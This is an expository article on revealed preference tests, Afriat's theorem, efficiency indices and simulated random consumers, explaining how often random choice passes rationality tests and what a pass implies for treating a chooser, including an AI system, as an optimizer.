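# How often random behavior passes rationality tests, and what that means for calling an AI system an optimizer

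## What a rationality test checks

A revealed preference test checks whether a set of observed choices could all have come from maximizing one stable preference. It requires only a record of what the chooser took and what else the chooser could have had. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s. Economists have since run such tests on household shopping records, children choosing between chips and juice boxes, drunk adults, and residents of a psychiatric hospital with its own token currency (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013, *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*). Researchers have recently run them on large language models too. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the tests to evaluate and even train AI systems, since the only data a researcher needs are a system's answers to made-up shopping problems.

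A pass is stronger evidence that the chooser is maximizing something if a chooser who maximizes nothing would rarely pass. On some tests, such a chooser would always pass, so passing them is no evidence of maximizing.

### How a choice reveals a preference

Suppose a shopper spends 10 dollars a week on apples and bread rolls. In week 1 apples cost 50 cents and rolls cost a dollar, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 8 rolls. In week 2 the prices swap, and the shopper buys 10 apples and no rolls. (Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, uses this example with quantities a tenth as large.)

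On a graph with apples on one axis and rolls on the other, the bundles that cost exactly 10 dollars form a straight line called the budget line. The affordable bundles, which lie on or below this line, make up the budget set. Week 1's line runs from 20 apples to 10 rolls, and week 2's runs from 10 apples to 20 rolls, so the two lines cross.

In week 1, the shopper could have bought 10 apples for 5 dollars and had 5 dollars left, but chose 4 apples and 8 rolls. If the shopper is maximizing anything that increases with more goods, then 4 apples and 8 rolls must rank strictly above 10 apples. But in week 2, the shopper chose the 10 apples when 4 apples and 8 rolls would have cost only 8 dollars, so the 10 apples must rank strictly above the other bundle. No stable ranking can satisfy both conditions.

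To state this generally, let $x^t$ be the shopper's bundle on occasion $t$ and $p^t$ the prices that day, so that $p^t \cdot x$ is what a bundle $x$ costs at those prices. Then define

$$x^t \, R \, x^s \ \text{ if } \ p^t \cdot x^t \geq p^t \cdot x^s, \qquad x^t \, P \, x^s \ \text{ if } \ p^t \cdot x^t > p^t \cdot x^s.$$

$R$ means that the shopper took $x^t$ when $x^s$ was affordable. $P$ means that $x^s$ was affordable with money left over.

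The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) rules out a contradiction between two bundles: if $x^t \, R \, x^s$ and the bundles differ, then not $x^s \, R \, x^t$. The apple shopper fails it. But choices can satisfy WARP and still go round in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, while no single pair looks wrong. The strong axiom (SARP) therefore forbids circles of any length. There may be no chain

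$$x^{t_1} \, R \, x^{t_2} \, R \dots R \, x^{t_K} \, R \, x^{t_1}$$

in which every link joins two different bundles.

SARP is a bit too strict for most purposes. Someone who cannot tell two brands of orange juice apart, and finds them at the same price, may well buy one today and the other tomorrow. That breaks both WARP and SARP, though nothing odd has happened. The generalized axiom (GARP) forgives ties of this kind and forbids only circles with a strict link in them. There may be no chain with

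$$x^{t_1} \, R \, x^{t_2} \, R \dots R \, x^{t_K} \quad \text{and} \quad x^{t_K} \, P \, x^{t_1}.$$

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that SARP fits maximizers who have exactly one best bundle in every budget set. GARP, the standard test, drops that requirement.

### Afriat's theorem

Every maximizer that prefers more to less satisfies GARP. If its utility function is $U$ (a rule that gives each bundle a number, higher for better), a forbidden circle would require $U(x^{t_1}) \geq U(x^{t_2}) \geq \dots > U(x^{t_1})$, which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. It is much less obvious that any set of choices such a maximizer could not make violates GARP.

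Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains them all. A function explains the purchases if it gives each chosen bundle at least as much utility as any other bundle affordable at the time. Requiring the function to be strictly increasing excludes constant functions, which describe a chooser indifferent between everything and fit any record. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that with no restriction on the utility function, there would therefore be nothing to test.

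The proof builds the utility function out of the data. When GARP holds, one can find for each occasion a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ such that

$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s, t.$$

Think of $u^t$ as the utility of the bundle on occasion $t$, and of $\lambda^t$ as what an extra dollar was worth that day. Showing that GARP guarantees such numbers is the hard part. Given the numbers, define

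$$U(x) = \min_t \, \left[ u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right].$$

At the bundle $x^t$, the inequalities make this minimum exactly $u^t$. Any other bundle $x$ that was affordable on occasion $t$ cost no more than $x^t$, so $p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$ is zero or negative and the score of $x$ is at most $u^t$. The shopper's actual purchase therefore always has the highest score, or ties for it, among the affordable bundles. Finding the numbers is a linear programming problem, which a computer solves quickly.

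Andrews emphasizes that if a record satisfies GARP, no cleverer test of utility maximization can therefore reject it on the same data. But the theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits. Usually many do, and a pass doesn't show which of them, if any, helped produce the choices. Andrews also warns that a system can be perfectly coherent in this sense and have a terrible objective.

### Scoring near misses

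GARP is all or nothing: one slip in fifty choices can be enough to fail it. So researchers usually report a score alongside the verdict, most often Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The recipe is to shrink every budget by a factor $e$ between 0 and 1 before comparing bundles, so that $x^t$ counts as preferred to $x^s$ only if $e \, p^t \cdot x^t \geq p^t \cdot x^s$, and likewise for strict preference. Shrinking the budgets deletes comparisons, and with enough of them gone no forbidden circle remains. The CCEI is the largest $e$ that does the job:

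$$\text{CCEI} = \sup \{ e : \text{the choices satisfy GARP with budgets shrunk by } e \}.$$

For the apple shopper, the week 2 comparison rests on an 8-dollar bundle in a 10-dollar budget. Shrink the budgets to just under 8 dollars and the comparison disappears, taking the contradiction with it, so the CCEI is 0.8. (The week 1 comparison would survive down to 0.5, but breaking one link is enough.)

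*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an exact interpretation of a CCEI of 0.95. Under some well-behaved utility function, each chosen bundle is at least as good as any bundle more than 5% cheaper. But under every such function, the chooser could have reached the same utility on at least one occasion while spending about 5% less, or less still.

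Papers often shorten this to "the chooser wastes 5% of income", but Echenique objects to that wording. Waste implies that the chooser could have reached some goal for less money, and no single utility function is compatible with inconsistent choices. If the goal is just to end up with the same bundles, the CCEI gives the wrong figure. The apple shopper could have bought each week's bundle in the other week for 13 dollars in total instead of 20, saving 35%, while the CCEI suggests 20%. Echenique also constructs two choosers who each have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. One alternates between the sets and the other follows one of them in nine periods out of ten, yet both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst circle in the data and not on how many circles there are. These objections don't apply to the exact reading, whose wording Echenique recommends.

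The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. This can happen when an unchosen bundle costs exactly the whole budget, because shrinking the budget even slightly removes the comparison between that bundle and the chosen one. Andrews shows that such exact matches are extremely unlikely when prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, provided that choosers spend their whole budget and make each choice separately.

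*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) finds no consensus in the literature on how high a CCEI must be to count as a pass. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, used 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and others use 0.90 or 0.99. A lower cutoff passes more people who are maximizing something but make mistakes, and also more people who are not maximizing anything.

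### What a pass is worth

Andreoni and colleagues describe an experiment with two budget lines, one lying wholly inside the other. Whatever a subject picks on the inner line was also affordable on the outer one, but nothing on the outer line is affordable on the inner one, so the subject's choices can't form a circle. Every subject therefore passes the test, including one who chooses by rolling dice. Annual household data can come close to this case because incomes grow from year to year while relative prices stay fairly steady, so the budget lines move outward without crossing much.

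A test's sensitivity also depends on where the budget lines cross, and it is greatest when they cross close to where people actually choose. If the lines meet only at a corner of the graph, a violation is possible but would take a very unusual pair of choices. If they cross in the middle while most people choose near the ends, the test will also miss a lot of irrational behavior.

All this fits into one ratio. Take some behavior that is not maximization and that one would like to rule out, such as picking at random, and call it the comparison behavior. The weight of a pass as evidence for an optimizer over that alternative is the likelihood ratio

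$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{optimizer})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{comparison behavior})}.$$

For the GARP test, the numerator is 1 if the optimizer makes no mistakes, by Afriat's theorem, and somewhat lower if it does. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on the denominator. When the comparison behavior is random choice, the denominator is the random pass rate, the share of randomly generated choice sets that satisfy the same test. The power of the test is one minus the random pass rate. If one budget line lies inside the other, the random pass rate is 1, the power is 0 and the ratio is 1, so a pass is no evidence at all. For one pair of budget lines that cross, Andreoni and colleagues report that choices spread evenly along the lines violate GARP only about 12% of the time. The random pass rate is then about 88%, and a pass favors the optimizer by a ratio of only about 1.14.

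A test's power is always calculated for an assumed kind of random behavior, so the same budgets have a different power when that assumption changes.

Andreoni and colleagues use "power" to mean a property of an experiment's design, which is how likely a violation is to show up given the budgets. They distinguish this from the power of an ordinary statistical test, which is the chance that a test computed from a sample rejects a null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. Measuring a design's power lets researchers compare one set of budgets with another. The measure makes sense only with an alternative to maximization, since if everyone satisfied GARP, every design would have zero power.

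Cherchye and colleagues, by contrast, build an ordinary statistical test, with random behavior rather than maximization as the null hypothesis. They reshuffle a person's purchasing patterns across the budgets many times and check whether the CCEI of the real record is unusually high compared with the reshuffled ones. In their paper, "power" means the chance of recognizing an approximate maximizer, whereas in the design sense it means the chance of catching a random chooser. The closest equivalent to the random pass rate in their test is the significance level, which is the chance of wrongly declaring a random chooser a maximizer.

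### Becker's random consumer

The random behavior usually used for comparison comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory". Becker imagined a consumer who has no preferences and maximizes nothing, but picks a point on the budget line with every point equally likely. If this consumer has 10 dollars and apples cost 50 cents, the number of apples bought will fall between 0 and 20 and average 10. If the price rises to a dollar, the range is 0 to 10 and the average is 5. On average, the consumer buys less of a good when its price rises, as textbook theory predicts for a rational shopper.

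*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) shows that the even spread is not needed. Suppose a consumer spends a random share $\alpha$ of income $I$ on apples at price $p$. Average purchases are then $\bar{\alpha} I / p$, where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average share. They fall as $p$ rises, whatever the distribution of $\alpha$, as long as the average share is above zero and does not change with the price. A utility maximizer who always spends a fixed share of income on each good (Cobb-Douglas preferences) has the same demand, so the average choices satisfy WARP.

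The result also holds when the consumer is compensated for the price rise. When apples cost 50 cents and rolls cost a dollar, the random consumer buys an average of 10 apples and 5 rolls. If the price of apples rises to a dollar, that bundle costs 15 dollars. A random consumer given 15 dollars then buys an average of 7.5 apples and 7.5 rolls. The average moves away from apples because the budget line has pivoted.

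Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014), in *Gary Becker, RIP*, cautions that although market demand slopes downward as predicted, the claim that markets allocate goods efficiently still needs consumers who optimize. Becker meant his argument to defend rational choice theory, on the grounds that the theory's market predictions hold even if its psychology is wrong. Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If the budget constraint alone explains the predictions, then the assumption of maximization is superfluous, and Becker's argument is a strange reason for keeping it. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, also judge the defense to be weak. The critics seem right, at least where the evidence is a downward-sloping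 demand curve, since random consumers produce one too.

Becker's result, however, is about averages. A random consumer's separate purchases will sometimes contradict each other, as the apple shopper's did. GARP applies to those separate purchases, so a random consumer can fail it, and how often that happens depends on the budgets. Becker invented this consumer to defend the theory, but it became the standard alternative hypothesis in tests of the theory. Moscati and Tubaro survey six experiments that use random choice on the budget line in this way, and in 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars based the first power index for revealed preference tests on simulated consumers of this kind.

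## Exact chances that random choices pass

Finding out how often random consumers pass a test usually takes a computer simulation, but a few small cases can be solved by hand. The simplest cases leave out prices. A chooser picks one option from each pair, and the random chooser used for comparison flips a fair coin for every pair.

### Choosing between pairs by coin flip

Three options make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Six of them match the six ways to rank three options. The other two are cyclic triads, in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Coin flips make all eight equally likely, so the random pass rate is 6/8, or 75%.

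With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and therefore $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible sets of answers. Each of the $n!$ rankings produces exactly one of these sets, and no two rankings produce the same one. So

$$\text{random pass rate} = \frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}.$$

| Options | Pairs | Rankings | Possible sets of answers | Random pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% | 1.33 |
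| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 11.7% | 8.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 32,768 | 2.2% | 46 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 2,097,152 | 0.24% | 416 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | about 35 trillion | about 1 in 10 million | about 10 million |

The last column is one divided by the random pass rate. It measures how strongly a pass favors an error-free optimizer over a coin flipper.

The pass rate falls so fast because each new option has to fit in with all the old ones. Suppose six options already form a ranking and a seventh is added. The chooser flips a coin to compare it with each of the six, which gives 64 possible outcomes. Only 7 of them fit the ranking, one for each place the new option could take, so the pass rate drops by a factor of about nine.

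### Counting cyclic triads

Even a chooser with a perfect ranking may make a few choices out of 45 that don't fit it. So researchers often count cyclic triads instead of requiring a perfect ranking, a method that goes back to Kendall and Babington Smith's *On the method of paired comparisons* (1940). Any inconsistency in the choices produces at least one cyclic triad. For example, if the chooser took A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, the choice between A and C must complete a triad. If the chooser took A, then A, C and D form a cyclic triad, and if the chooser took C, then A, B and C do.

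Nobody needs to inspect the triples one by one. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option that wins $s$ of its comparisons is the top of $s(s-1)/2$ such triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cyclic ones:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{6}\,n(n-1)(n-2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i(s_i-1).$$

Five options with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins form 10 triples. In 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of them, one option beats the other two, so the remaining 2 are cyclic.

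The largest possible number of cyclic triads is $(n^3-n)/24$ when $n$ is odd and $(n^3-4n)/24$ when $n$ is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is one minus the ratio of the observed count to this maximum, so it equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when the count reaches the maximum.

With seven options, a coin flipper still gets an average coefficient of 0.375. Each triple is cyclic with probability 1/4, so the 35 triples include 8.75 cyclic triads on average, and the maximum is 14. With more options the average falls toward 0, because the maximum approaches a quarter of all triples, as *On the number of 5-cycles in a tournament* (2014) notes. So when there are many options, a cycle rate of 25% is about as inconsistent as choices can get. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, use this 25% as one of their baselines for language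 models choosing between films.

The number of triads can also be used to test whether a record is significantly better than coin flipping. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* lists the most triads a record can have and still pass, with the limit set so that coin flips pass less than about 5% of the time. With three, four or five options, no record can pass, because coin flips give a perfect ranking too often (11.7% of the time with five options). The limit is 1 triad with six options, 3 with seven, 7 with eight and 13 with nine.

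That last limit is lenient. Nine options make 84 triples, so a chooser could choose cyclically in 15% of them and still pass as significantly better than random choice. Passing is decent evidence that the choices aren't pure noise, but weak evidence that the chooser has a single ranking.

One also cannot compare coefficients across tests of different sizes. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that for a chooser with an evenly spaced ranking and a fixed amount of noise, the expected number of cyclic triads grows only in proportion to the list length $n$. The maximum possible number grows like $n^3$, so this chooser's coefficient approaches 1 as the list gets longer, even though its noise stays the same.

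### Two budget lines

Budgets are different because the shopper picks from a continuous line, and how much one choice rules out depends on where the lines cross. Suppose a shopper has an income of 2 on each of two occasions. Goods 1 and 2 cost 2 and 1 on the first occasion, and 1 and 2 on the second. The first budget line runs from 1 unit of good 1 alone to 2 units of good 2 alone, and the second runs from 2 units of good 1 alone to 1 unit of good 2 alone. They cross where the shopper buys 2/3 of a unit of each good.

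The choices violate WARP only if each bundle was affordable when the consumer chose the other. Good 1 ranges from 0 to 1 on the first line, and the bundles with at least 2/3 of a unit fit inside the second budget, so a third of the line does. By symmetry, a third of the second line lies inside the first budget. A consumer who picks uniformly at random from each line picks from both thirds with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and so passes 89% of the time. GARP gives the same answer, since it treats only exact ties differently and those have probability zero. An optimizer always passes, so a pass is only 9/8 times as likely from an optimizer as from a random consumer.

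Better prices help, but only up to a point. Take any two budget lines that cross, with good 1 on the horizontal axis. Let the steeper line meet the axes at $a_1$ and $b_1$, let the flatter one meet the horizontal axis at $a_2$, which is larger than $a_1$, and let them cross at $(x, y)$. The part of the steeper line inside the other budget runs from the crossing down to the horizontal axis. That is a share $q = y/b_1$ of the line. The part of the flatter line inside the other budget runs from the crossing up to the vertical axis, a share $x/a_2$. Since $(x,y)$ lies on the steeper line, $x/a_1 = 1 - q$, and therefore

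$$P(\text{violation}) = q \cdot \frac{x}{a_2} < q \cdot \frac{x}{a_1} = q(1-q) \leq \frac{1}{4}.$$

With any pair of two-good budgets, a consumer who chooses uniformly at random therefore fails the test less than a quarter of the time. If the budgets are nested, so that their lines never cross, the failure rate is zero.

The violation rate gets close to 1/4 when the lines cross near their middles and have almost the same slope. For a mirror-image pair like the one above, where one good costs $r$ times as much as the other, the rate is $1/(1+r)^2$, which is 11% at $r = 2$ and nearly 23% at $r = 1.1$.

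Under the strict test, two almost identical price lists catch more random choosers than lists that differ more, but they catch fewer once the researcher forgives small mistakes, because the violations are tiny. At $r = 1.1$, the worst possible pair of choices still has a CCEI of 0.91, so everybody passes with a cutoff of 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.95, the random pass rate is about 95% at $r = 1.1$ and 91% at $r = 2$.

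### Adding more budgets

A record passes only if no pair of choices in it conflicts, so every additional crossing gives a random consumer another chance to fail. One can see how much this matters by offering the same two budgets $k$ times each. GARP allows the shopper to pick different bundles from the same line, because they cost the same. It fails as soon as at least one choice from the first line lands in its inner third and at least one choice from the second line does too. All $k$ choices from a line miss the inner third with probability $(2/3)^k$, so

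$$\text{random pass rate} = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k\right]^2.$$

The chance of passing is 89% for $k = 1$, as before, and falls to 69% for $k = 2$, 25% for $k = 5$ and 3.4% for $k = 10$. Ten choices from each of the two budgets therefore make a fairly demanding test, even though one choice from each makes a rather weak one.

Ten choices on each line make 100 crossing pairs. If those pairs were independent, the random pass rate would be $(8/9)^{100}$, or less than 1 in 100,000. The true rate is far higher because the pairs share choices. If all ten choices on one line happen to fall outside the inner third, none of the 100 pairs is a violation. Counting crossings therefore shows whether power rises or falls but badly overstates how large it is. For designs with many different budgets or more goods, the overlaps soon become too complicated for a formula, so researchers use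 simulations instead.

### How much a theory can rule out

The calculations so far give the chance that random choices on a particular test fit one theory, that the chooser has a stable ranking. One can also ask how many questions a test needs before at least one pattern of answers would violate a theory, whichever questions it contains. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, from statistical learning theory. It is the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits the theory, which makes it the length of the longest test that random choices would always pass.

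For rankings of $N$ options, the VC dimension is $N-1$, a result that Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai. We can see why by drawing each option as a dot and each question as a line joining the two options it compares. If the lines form no closed loop, every possible set of answers fits some ranking. At most $N-1$ lines can be drawn without forming a loop, and if each option on a loop is chosen over the next, no ranking fits the answers.

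A test can have more questions than the VC dimension and still rarely detect random choices. If ten questions link ten options in a single loop, only 2 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fail, so a coin flipper passes 99.8% of the time. If the questions instead cover all 45 pairs of the same ten options, a coin flipper almost never passes.

But the VC dimension does limit how long a coin flipper can keep passing. Salant cites a theorem that Sauer, and independently Shelah and Perles, proved about how many patterns of answers a theory can fit. If the VC dimension is $D$ and the test has $m$ different two-way questions, then

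$$\text{random pass rate} \leq \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{i=0}^{D} \binom{m}{i}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of getting at most $D$ heads in $m$ coin flips. When $D$ is 10, this chance is 59% for 20 questions, 5% for 30 and 0.1% for 40. This holds even if the test's designer wants the theory to pass.

The VC dimension also governs how many examples prediction requires. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proves that rational choice over $N$ options is learnable from a number of examples proportional to $N$, meaning that an observer who sees that many randomly drawn choices can very probably predict most of the rest. Kalai also shows that rational choice is optimal in this respect among classes of choice behavior that treat all the options alike.

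Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, apply the same measure to choices between bets. They imagine a theorist, Alice, who designs a questionnaire and reports that the answers fit her theory. Bob, a journal editor, suspects that any answers would have fit. If the questionnaire has more questions than the theory's VC dimension, Bob can be sure that some answers would have refuted the theory.

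A bet here is a list of payoffs, one for each possible state of the world, and all the choosers are risk-neutral. Basu and Echenique compare three theories:

- **Expected utility.** The chooser gives each state a probability and takes the bet with the higher average payoff. The VC dimension grows only linearly with the number of states. With 10 states, 11 questions are enough to satisfy Bob.
- **Choquet expected utility.** The chooser weights events by numbers that need not add up as probabilities do. The VC dimension grows exponentially, so Bob needs more than 250 questions for 10 states and more than 180,000 for 20.
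- **Max-min expected utility.** The chooser considers a whole set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the worst average payoff that any of them gives. With three or more states the VC dimension is infinite, and no number of questions is enough.

Economists developed the second and third theories partly because many people avoid bets with unknown odds, which expected utility cannot explain. The extra flexibility can also let a theory fit random choices. Suppose every question asks whether the chooser would accept some bet or rather have nothing. A max-min chooser turns a bet down if even one distribution in the set gives it a negative average. With three states, Alice can write a list of bets, as long as she likes, in which each bet has a distribution that gives a negative average to that bet and no other. Whichever bets a subject rejects, Alice can put the matching distributions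 into the set, and the theory fits. Someone who answers by flipping a coin therefore always passes, and fitting the theory to the answers so far does not help predict the next one.

A theory with infinite VC dimension can still be falsified. Max-min choosers rank all the bets, so if Bob picks ten bets and asks about all 45 pairs, a coin flipper passes at most about once in 10 million tries. Basu and Echenique suggest two remedies: the analyst can control which questions the subject gets, or restrict the theory, for example by capping how many corners the set of distributions may have.

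## Bronars's power index and simulated random consumers

*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the standard simulation for cases too complicated to solve by hand. The simulation takes the budgets that real people faced, has Becker's random consumer choose purchases from them many times, and counts how often those purchases violate GARP.

Varian had earlier tested GARP on aggregate purchase data. Hammond and Traub (2012) write in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* that Bronars wanted to show that even such data could refute GARP. This was worth checking because the budget lines in annual data may hardly cross.

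### The procedure

1. Take the prices $p^t$ and the total spending $m^t$ from each occasion $t$ in the real record.
2. For each occasion, draw random shares of spending $w_1^t, \dots, w_K^t$ that add up to 1, one for each of the $K$ goods.
3. Turn the shares into quantities, $q_k^t = w_k^t \, m^t / p_k^t$.
4. Test the whole simulated record for GARP.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $S$ times. If $M$ of the simulated records violate GARP, the power index is $M/S$.

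The random pass rate is one minus Bronars's index. For the mirror-image pair of budgets in the last section, where one good costs twice as much as the other, the simulated index would be close to the exact value of 1/9.

Step 2 is easy with two goods: draw a number between 0 and 1 and spend that share on the first good. With more goods, one has to make every combination of shares equally likely. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, gives a short recipe. Draw a uniform random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 for each good, and set

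$$w_k = \frac{-\ln u_k}{\sum_j -\ln u_j}.$$

Estimates of Bronars power are more precise when more random records are simulated. The function in R Documentation's *Computes the Bronars power index for a given axiom* simulates 1,000 records by default, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points when the true power is 75%. With 10,000 records, the standard error is about 0.4 points. Published figures can differ by more than this. For one experiment on generosity, the original paper reported a power of 78.1%, while Hjertstrand got 74.3% from 10,000 simulated records. Chance would rarely produce such a gap unless the original simulation was quite small, so that simulation probably used few draws or drew the choices a little differently.

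### Three kinds of random consumer

Bronars proposed three ways of drawing the shares. Method 1 simulates Becker's consumer, who is equally likely to pick any point on the budget line. It is now the usual choice, and "the Bronars index" without further explanation normally means Method 1.

Method 1 and Method 2 both draw random budget shares that average $1/K$ for each good, but they differ in how widely the shares spread around that average. With two goods, Andreoni and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.289 for Method 1 and 0.238 for Method 2. Drawing a uniform number for each good and dividing each by their sum, without the logarithms, gives the second figure. A consumer simulated this way spends between a quarter and three quarters of the budget on the first good two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under Method 1.

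Method 3 centers the random shares on the shares that people chose. If subjects kept an average of 70% of their money on a given budget, the simulated subjects also keep 70% on average, with random variation. This makes the simulated choices look more like the real ones, though they have no preference behind them.

### Two experiments side by side

Andreoni and colleagues ran all three methods on the budgets of two experiments. The first, which James Andreoni and John Miller published in 2002, had 142 subjects each make eight decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and another person. The tokens were worth different amounts to the two people, so giving up a dollar brought the other person anywhere from 33 cents to 3 dollars. Economists can treat the two payments as two goods and the exchange rate between them as the price. A subject who values both payments, in whatever proportion,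 should satisfy GARP.

In the second experiment, by Andreoni and William Harbaugh, subjects chose gambles. They picked a prize and a probability of winning it from a budget line, where larger prizes came with lower probabilities. This experiment used more budgets than the first.

| Choices | Altruism: violate GARP | Altruism: CCEI below 0.95 | Risk: violate GARP | Risk: CCEI below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
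| Method 1 | 75% | 59% | 91% | 80% |
| Method 2 | 59% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Method 3 | 44% | 27% | 86% | 68% |
| Real subjects | 9% | 2% | 44% | 14% |

In both experiments, real subjects violated GARP much less often than any of the simulated ones. But how strongly a pass supports optimization depends on how the random consumers are simulated. In the altruism experiment, a pass favors an error-free optimizer over a random consumer by a ratio of 4 under Method 1 and 1.8 under Method 3, so reporting only the Method 1 ratio would make the test look more than twice as informative as reporting only the Method 3 ratio.

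Method 3 produces more violations than Method 2 in the risk experiment but fewer in the altruism experiment. In the risk experiment, the shares from Methods 2 and 3 have almost the same spread (standard deviations of 0.238 and 0.237), so the difference must come mainly from where the shares are centered. Random deviations from subjects' average choices were apparently more likely to cause a violation than deviations from an even split. In the altruism experiment, Method 3 has the smallest spread of the three methods and produces the fewest violations.

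The raw failure rates were 9% for the altruism subjects and 44% for the risk subjects, which makes the altruism subjects look about five times as consistent. The risk experiment's tougher budgets explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Under Method 1, the altruism subjects failed about an eighth as often as random consumers on the same budgets, while the risk subjects failed about half as often.

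When the test requires only a CCEI of 0.95, the random pass rate under Method 1 rises from 25% to 41% in the altruism experiment and from 9% to 20% in the risk experiment. The ratio favoring an error-free optimizer over a random consumer therefore falls from 4 to 2.4 in the first and from about 11 to 5 in the second. But far fewer real subjects fail in the risk experiment, 14% instead of 44%, which suggests that most of their violations were slips, smaller than the violations random consumers usually commit. Whether the looser test is better depends on how one combines the pass rates of real subjects and random consumers. Selten's measure of predictive success is designed to combine them.

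Hammond and Traub show how leniency weakens a test, using an example small enough to check by hand. A shopper with 100 dollars faces prices of 1.25 and 1 dollars and buys 64 units of the first good and 20 of the second. If the prices then swap and the shopper picks a random point on the new budget line, the two choices have a 5/9 (56%) chance of being consistent. If the test accepts an efficiency of 0.9, the chance rises to 7/9 (78%). Forgiving a waste of 10 dollars therefore halves the chance of catching a random second choice, from 4/9 to 2/9.

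A low-scoring subject therefore needs a separate check. A CCEI of 0.8 shows only that someone's choices are consistent once budgets shrink by a fifth, and random choices may well meet that standard too. Hjertstrand reports such a check for another experiment on giving, in which 76 subjects made 50 decisions each. For each subject, the simulation measured how often uniformly random choices would violate GARP with budgets multiplied by that subject's own CCEI. The average was 98.5%, so for most subjects the 50 decisions were a demanding test even after the adjustment. For one subject it was only 44%, so more than half of random consumers would have done as well.

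Random behavior passes much less often when the test includes even a few more decisions. Andreoni and Miller gave another group of 34 subjects 11 decisions instead of eight. In Hjertstrand's simulations, the random pass rate was about 26% with eight decisions and 6% with 11.

### Aizcorbe's lower bound

A researcher has to run a new simulation for every set of budgets, so a formula would be more convenient. But multiplying the chances for all pairs of budgets overstates the power, because the pairs share choices. Aizcorbe (1991), in *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, raised this objection to treating all pairs as independent when searching for WARP violations.

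Aizcorbe's remedy was to use only sets of comparisons that are independent, which gives a lower bound on the power. The simplest way to see why this works is to sort the budgets into pairs so that no budget appears twice. Let $\pi_j$ be the chance that random choices violate WARP on pair $j$. Since the pairs share no choices, their chances multiply, and

$$\text{power} \geq 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

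This is a lower bound because it ignores every violation between budgets in different pairs. Those violations can only make a random consumer more likely to fail.

We can apply the bound to the earlier example, in which a shopper faces each of two budgets ten times. Pairing each choice from the first budget with one from the second gives ten separate pairs, each with a 1/9 chance of a violation. The bound is therefore $1 - (8/9)^{10}$, or 69%. The true power is 96.6%, so the bound greatly understates it, which is safer than overstating it.

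A high lower bound on power makes a simulation unnecessary, but a test with a low bound may still be powerful. In the altruism experiment, the eight budgets form at most four non-overlapping pairs. As the last section showed, a uniformly random consumer violates the test on any pair of two-good budgets at most a quarter of the time. A bound built from such pairs could not exceed $1 - (3/4)^4$, or 68%, however well the budgets were placed, yet the simulated power was 75%.

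The five-step procedure above already deals with the overlap because it draws whole records and tests each one as a whole. But Andreoni and colleagues also take Aizcorbe's point more broadly, as a complaint that the simulated consumer's choices on different budgets are unrelated. A real person who is generous on one budget tends to be generous on the next, even if that person isn't maximizing anything. Fixing this requires a different comparison behavior, such as one built from subjects' actual choices, rather than more simulations.

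### How close a pass came to a failure

The Bronars index with Method 1 depends only on the budgets, so it is the same for everyone who faces the same budgets. It therefore doesn't reflect that someone who passed with choices near the points where budget lines cross came closer to failing than someone whose choices were far from every crossing.

Andreoni and colleagues propose three indices that measure this for each subject. The indices help judge whether the budgets were well placed for the people who took the test. They are distances or efficiencies rather than probabilities, so none can replace the random pass rate in a likelihood ratio.

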